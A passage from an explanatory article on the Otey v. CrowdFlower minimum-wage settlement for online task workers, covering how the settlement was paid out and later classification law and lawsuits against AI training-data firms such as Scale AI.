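The third version replaced the second version's online claims process with checks that Simpluris, the company administering the settlement, would mail to all workers with the notice. Each check was printed with the sentence "By negotiating this check, I consent to join the FLSA collective action". Workers who cashed it opted in and gave up FLSA claims going back to October 2009, while the rest kept those claims, as far as time limits allowed. Simpluris would send reminders and reissue checks for three years, which raised the cost of administration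 to as much as $70,000, from the $29,437 the parties had estimated for the second version.

If money was still left, Simpluris would divide it among the people who had cashed their checks, up to one dollar for each dollar they had earned on AMT. The parties would ask the court what to do with any remainder.

### What the workers stood to get

The fund averaged about $14.89 per worker, but each award was proportional to the worker's earnings. The parties expected awards to range from $2.09 to $3,230.49 if everybody took part.

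If the lowest award went to someone who had earned exactly $5, the settlement paid about 42 cents for each dollar earned. At that rate, the highest earner had made about $7,700 from CrowdFlower, and the average worker about $36 in nearly six years. Someone paid $2.50 an hour would have received about $1.05 more per hour, or 22% of the gap between that pay and the $7.25 minimum wage. The first deal would have covered about 53% of the gap for its 100 workers, so those workers did worse under the final version.

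They could catch up if enough other people left their checks uncashed. If the one-dollar limit included the original check, people who cashed theirs would reach the limit, and recover the same 53%, when they accounted for about 42% or less of the group's total earnings.

These amounts are small compared with what CrowdFlower might have owed. At $2.50 an hour, the whole group's unpaid minimum wages would be about $1.35 million, or $2.7 million with liquidated damages. The workers had not won, though, and many could no longer have sued for all of that money. The settlement counted nearly six years of earnings, but a contributor who first joined in July 2015 could ordinarily have claimed for at most three.

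CrowdFlower's finances were another reason to accept a smaller settlement. The parties had argued that the company probably could not pay a large judgment and that one could put it out of business. This time CrowdFlower supported the argument with a statement from an accountant who had reviewed its financial documents. Tigar found the statement sufficient, but CrowdFlower filed it under seal, so the public cannot check how serious the risk was.

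### The workers left out

Contributors on CrowdFlower's other channels received nothing. The plaintiffs called this "a matter of administrative necessity", because the parties could reasonably identify only AMT workers as having earned at least $5. CrowdFlower added that none of the other contributors had joined the case or filed their own. But nobody had sent them the notice, so this is weak evidence that they did not want to take legal action.

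A better argument was that the settlement took no claims away from workers on channels other than AMT. The main danger for them was delay, because their time to sue was running out. The plaintiffs asked Tigar to pause the limitations period on those workers' claims from the conditional certification until he approved the settlement, and CrowdFlower did not object. Tigar refused, 22 months after the certification, because Otey, Greth and Miller had all worked through AMT and could not make the request for people on other channels. A worker from another channel would have to sue before asking for the pause.

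Otey gave up his Oregon claims. The other Oregon workers kept theirs but got nothing for them.

### Finding and paying the workers

The parties had to subpoena AMT for the workers' names and addresses. About one in six workers (3,234) did not appear to have given their full legal names. Some had given a screen name, an email address or a business name. Another 73 had incomplete mailing addresses, and 636 had addresses outside the United States.

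In September 2015 the parties asked to change the settlement to deal with these problems, and on October 15 the district court refused. Tigar objected to two of the changes. Under one, Simpluris would have emailed people whose names or addresses were missing to ask for them, and warned that they might have to show identification such as a passport. Tigar asked why they should have to do this when everyone else would get a check automatically.

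The parties also wanted to exclude the 636 people with foreign mailing addresses, arguing that a worker abroad can make an internet connection look American. Tigar pointed out that a student or someone working temporarily in the United States might give a home address abroad. He called the change a "one-way ratchet" because the parties had not proposed adding people with American mailing addresses and foreign internet addresses.

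The parties dropped both proposals, and on January 26, 2016 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the rest. Simpluris would combine payments for 65 people who seemed to have more than one account. The settlement would exclude 300 people because they had earned less than $5 after AMT deducted its fee.

Tigar also allowed administration costs to rise from $70,000 to $98,898. CrowdFlower's total payment did not increase, so nearly all of the extra presumably came out of the workers' fund. Subtracting the full increase leaves about $268,775, or an average of $13.65 for each remaining worker.

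Tigar also corrected the payment deadline. The agreement had required CrowdFlower to pay within five days of the settlement's "Effective Date", but that date could not occur until CrowdFlower had paid. He gave the company 60 days from his order, and the checks had to go out within 14 business days after it paid. On that schedule, workers should have received them by about mid-April 2016 and could have asked for replacements until about April 2019.

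Nearly 20,000 workers could take part in the deal, but only those who cashed their checks settled their claims. Penton (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Workers' Deal Edits OK'd In Min. Wage Suit*, reported that it settled the claims of all nearly 20,000. There appears to be no public record of how many workers cashed their checks, how much money was left over or how the case formally closed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) now has a form for reporting on settlement payments, which includes a field for the number and total value of uncashed checks.

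## What the case changed, and did not change, for online task workers

Some people took *Otey* as a sign that minimum-wage law could apply to online task work, while others pointed out that the settlement left the legal question open. There is also an argument for giving task workers a pay floor or other rights of their own, whether or not they are employees. Courts and lawmakers have since tried versions of all these ideas, though mostly for other kinds of workers.

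### The argument that minimum-wage law reaches online work

This argument is older than the suit. In *Working for (Virtually) Minimum Wage* (2009), law professor Miriam Cherry argued that the FLSA would serve its purposes best if it covered virtual work in the United States. CrowdFlower later raised two issues that she had said a lawsuit might raise: whether the workers were employees or contractors, and whether some of them were volunteers or people at leisure.

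Mark Potashnick, one of Otey's lawyers, told Essif in 2013 that if the suit failed, companies could "subvert the U.S. minimum wage" by moving more and more tasks online. Catherine Ruckelshaus of the National Employment Law Project thought that labor law would eventually catch up with the technology and that such low pay would not last. Lawyers writing about the suit for business readers also treated it as a live dispute. Mondaq's *Crowdsourcing And The FLSA* described the contributors' status as the crux of the case.

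The rulings support this view only in part. Judge Tigar did not let CrowdFlower use workers' contracts with AMT to avoid the FLSA, but he never applied the test for employee status. In July 2015, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the collective action final certification "for settlement purposes only".

### What the settlement left as it was

While the settlement was pending, The Nation wrote that it might bring the claimants back pay but that questions remained about how to regulate the industry. In *Lost in a Crowd*, a later report for a network of workers' rights lawyers, Cherry (2025) called *Otey* a case of first impression, meaning that it raised a question no court had yet decided. She wrote that after the case settled, attention shifted to the fight over rideshare drivers.

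Because the case settled, it set no precedent on whether contributors were employees. Later courts in the Ninth Circuit have cited *Otey* mainly on how to judge whether an FLSA settlement is fair, an issue Tigar decided at length. Even if he had ruled that contributors were employees, his ruling would not have bound other judges. To get a binding ruling, the workers would have needed to win on appeal, after a trial they might have lost.

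The approved deal also left CrowdFlower free to keep paying by the task, treating contributors as contractors and posting work on AMT. The company renamed itself Figure Eight in 2018. A year later Appen, an Australian company that supplies data for training AI, bought it for $175 million up front. According to Cherry, workers on Appen's platform have organized a union in cooperation with the one at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

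Pay on AMT seems to have stayed low. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) draws on a browser extension that recorded 2,676 people doing 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted far more work. The workers chose to install the extension, and not all of them lived in the United States, so the data do not show how many were underpaid under American law. Still, $2 an hour is close to what CrowdFlower's contributors had earned before the settlement.

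More recent pay figures vary widely. Cherry reported in 2025 that researchers had found average pay below $2 an hour on many task platforms. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, November 2026) described platforms such as Mercor recruiting specialists to train AI models for $100 an hour or more. A worker paid that rate would gain little from a minimum-wage claim unless much of the work was unpaid. Some lower-paid workers do have unpaid time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists waiting for work and unpaid training among their problems, along with low wages.

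### A German court decides the question

On December 1, 2020, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a task worker was an employee. No court had ruled in *Otey* on whether task workers were employees.

The man worked through an online platform, but he did the tasks in person at shops and gas stations, where he photographed how they displayed goods. He had done 2,978 tasks in 11 months when the platform stopped offering him work. He could turn down any task, but once he accepted one, he usually had two hours to finish it and had to follow the platform's instructions. He earned experience points for each completed task, and more points gave him access to better pay.

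According to Cherry, the court reasoned that the platform had organized the work so that it controlled where, when and how the worker did his tasks, and what they involved. German law treats someone under that kind of control as an employee. The court held that he was still an employee even though he could refuse tasks, because the points system gave him a reason to keep accepting them.

This part of the ruling would have been most useful to Otey. CrowdFlower had relied on a similar freedom, yet it too offered people better or worse tasks depending on their results. Otey's case was weaker on place and time, since he could work from anywhere, while the German worker had to visit a gas station and report back within two hours. The legal test is also different, because German law requires personal dependence, which comes mainly from having to follow instructions, while the FLSA test is economic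 dependence.

The German worker also had a good reason to continue his case alone, because he had lost what amounted to a regular part-time job, while Otey's lawyer had asked for $280. He was ruled an employee but did not get his job back, because the court held that the platform had validly ended his employment with a later notice of termination. The court sent his claim for pay back to a lower court.

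### Making the company prove its case

In *Otey*, the workers had to prove that they were employees. Two newer sets of rules put more of that burden on the company.

California uses what lawyers call the ABC test. The state's Supreme Court adopted it for minimum-wage claims in 2018, and the legislature later wrote it into section 2775 of the Labor Code. Under this test a worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following, as King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* sets out:

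- **A:** the company does not control or direct the work, either under the contract or in practice;
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

CrowdFlower would probably have failed the ABC test on part B alone, because the tasks were its usual business. A court would then not have needed to settle the harder argument about control. But the test is California law, so it would not have helped Otey in Oregon or Greth in Georgia.

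California voters removed app-based drivers from the test in 2020 by passing Proposition 22, which gave the drivers a smaller package of benefits. Cherry worries that such compromises overlook crowdworkers and leave them without even partial protection. That is a fair worry in most states, but crowdworkers in California benefited from being overlooked because they kept the stronger rule.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers both online and in-person work. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. It creates a presumption of employment where the facts point to "direction and control", whatever the contract calls the relationship. The platform then has to prove that the worker is not an employee. Workers and national authorities can both ask for a ruling on a worker's status.

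The directive is less strict in one important way than California's test, which presumes from the start that a worker is an employee. Under the directive, a worker must first point to signs of control, and what counts depends partly on each country's law and practice. The same platform's workers could be employees in one country and not in another. Contributors like CrowdFlower's would at least have had many signs of control to point to.

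The federal test in the United States still combines many factors, and how strictly the government enforces it changes with the administration. A 2024 Labor Department rule listed six main factors for investigators to consider and gave none a fixed weight. On May 1, 2025, the department told investigators to stop applying the rule. Eight days later it dropped an investigation of Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to AI developers, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day*. The department had been investigating possible FLSA violations since at least August 2024. Workers can still sue under the FLSA themselves, and courts still follow their own precedents, such as *Real* in the Ninth Circuit.

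### The suits over AI training data

Scale AI's business resembles CrowdFlower's. It pays large numbers of people to label images, write sample answers and rate what chatbots produce, and it even calls them "Contributors". Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) gives the filing date as December 10, 2024. Like Otey, McKinney also sued people who ran the company, including Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive.

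According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney said that Scale had recruited workers with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused their pay when a project ran past its time limit. He also accused the company of taking periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moving people to lower-paying projects without notice, according to King & Siegel. His lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm said that Scale demanded unpaid training. CrowdFlower had also made contributors train before they started the actual task.

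Scale denied the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle them. According to King & Siegel, the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026.

For everyone in the class, the period begins exactly four years before McKinney sued. That is one advantage over Otey's federal claim, in which each worker's time to sue kept running until that worker joined the case.

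The Scale settlement is also larger per person. One of the lawyers suing Scale estimated in December 2024 that Scale had misclassified between 10,000 and 20,000 people in California, Cherry reports. If the class is about that size, the settlement comes to between $625 and $1,250 per person before fees and costs, compared with about $29 in the CrowdFlower settlement. Part of the difference is probably due to higher promised pay and the wider range of claims under California law, including overtime and missed breaks.

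King & Siegel, a firm that represents employees, saw Scale's $12.5 million payment as a sign of how hard the ABC test is for companies like Scale. That is plausible, but the payment is weak evidence of who would have won, because a company of Scale's size might pay that much to avoid a trial it expected to win. A 2025 investment by Meta had valued Scale at more than $29 billion, and the payment is less than 0.05% of that.

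Other workers have brought related suits:

- **Amber Rogowicz**, who worked for Scale's subsidiary Outlier, sued in January 2025 and said her pay had fallen $1 an hour below California's minimum wage. She used a state law that lets workers sue on the government's behalf, with most of any recovery going to the state. Cherry describes her suit and the next one.
- **Schuster v. Scale AI**, filed in federal court the same month, is mainly about psychological harm. The plaintiffs say that Scale exposed them to disturbing material after telling them they would be working on AI for scientific uses.
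- **Chloe Agape** of New York sued Scale and the staffing firm HireArt in May 2025. As Gazetteer SF reported, she started as a contractor, became an hourly employee and then moved to a salary, and said she had done similar work throughout.
- **Surge AI**, a smaller rival of Scale, faces a proposed class action in California from the law firm that brought McKinney's case. Dzieza, in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*, reported claims of very close control and of unpaid training and testing.

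None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether the workers were employees. McKinney's, the best-documented outcome, followed the same course as *Otey*. In both cases, workers claimed they had been misclassified, the company denied it, and the two sides settled before any court decided who was right. Settling lets workers get money without risking a loss, and it lets the company avoid a ruling that other workers could use.

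A settlement can still change workers' status if someone insists on it. San Francisco's city attorney sued WorkWhile, an app that supplies temporary staff to hospitality and food businesses, for misclassifying its workers. Cherry reports that WorkWhile agreed to pay $1 million to 7,500 workers and to make its workers employees. Jiménez (2026) reports in *Gig firm WorkWhile to pay $2.3 million to settle San Francisco lawsuit* that the city attorney's office reached a $2.3 million settlement with the company in October 2026. The city had an easier case than Otey because WorkWhile's staff worked next to regular employees who did the same jobs. A city attorney can also hold out for a change in how a company operates, while Otey and Greth had no continuing jobs at CrowdFlower to improve.

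### Rights that do not depend on being an employee

All of this litigation is based on the assumption that only employees can have a minimum wage. Cherry (2018) noted in *The Sharing Economy and the Edges of Contract Law* that contract law does little to settle who is an employee on new platforms. Online work can be even harder to classify when a company disguises it as entering a code or turns it into a game. CrowdFlower, for example, had game players do tasks in exchange for a virtual tractor.

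Lukas Biewald seemed open to a pay floor two years before the suit. In a 2010 interview that Essif quoted, he called accusations of exploitation "totally fair criticisms" and said "I think there should be a minimum wage". He did not explain how it would work or whether it would cover contractors.

Lawmakers have since given some rights to workers without making them employees, and Cherry describes several examples. New York City's Freelance Isn't Free Act, passed in 2016, gives freelancers a right to full and timely payment. It also requires a written contract, but only for work worth at least $800, far more than the roughly $36 that the average worker in the CrowdFlower settlement had earned in nearly six years. India's social security code makes platforms pay 1% to 2% of their turnover into a welfare fund for gig workers but, like the New York law, doesn't set an hourly wage.

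The closest model for a pay floor is New York City's minimum for food delivery workers, which applies even though the apps treat them as contractors. A similar minimum for task work would avoid years of argument over control and permanence. It would also protect people like Otey, who worked for hundreds of requesters and might not count as anyone's employee.

Cherry is wary of "hybrid" categories because they tend to give workers only some of an employee's rights. In her 2025 report, she favors a presumption of employment and protections designed for platform work. That approach seems safer for people who work regularly for one company, as Greth did. It protects someone who spends ten minutes on a task and never returns less well, because a company could more easily rebut the presumption.

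A pay floor of either kind might also leave some people without work. Essif recounts that Jonathan Last, a journalist who had tried AMT, argued that task work creates opportunities because nobody asks for credentials and there is no discrimination in hiring. An American minimum would not cover workers abroad, who already made up about half of CrowdFlower's workforce, so customers could send more of the work to them. How much would move probably depends on the task, since checking an American store's address by telephone is harder to send abroad than labeling a photograph.

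The effect of a minimum wage also depends on which minutes count as work. Making a worker an employee does not settle this. Agape said that Scale failed to pay her for meetings and calls even after making her an employee. Hara and colleagues found that their estimates of hourly pay depended on how they treated time spent searching for tasks and doing work that requesters rejected. CrowdFlower had the timing data to set a minimum price for each kind of task. But if the law had required $7.25 an hour only for time in "work mode", which came after the training, someone who trained for 15 minutes and then worked for 15 would have averaged about $3.63 an hour.
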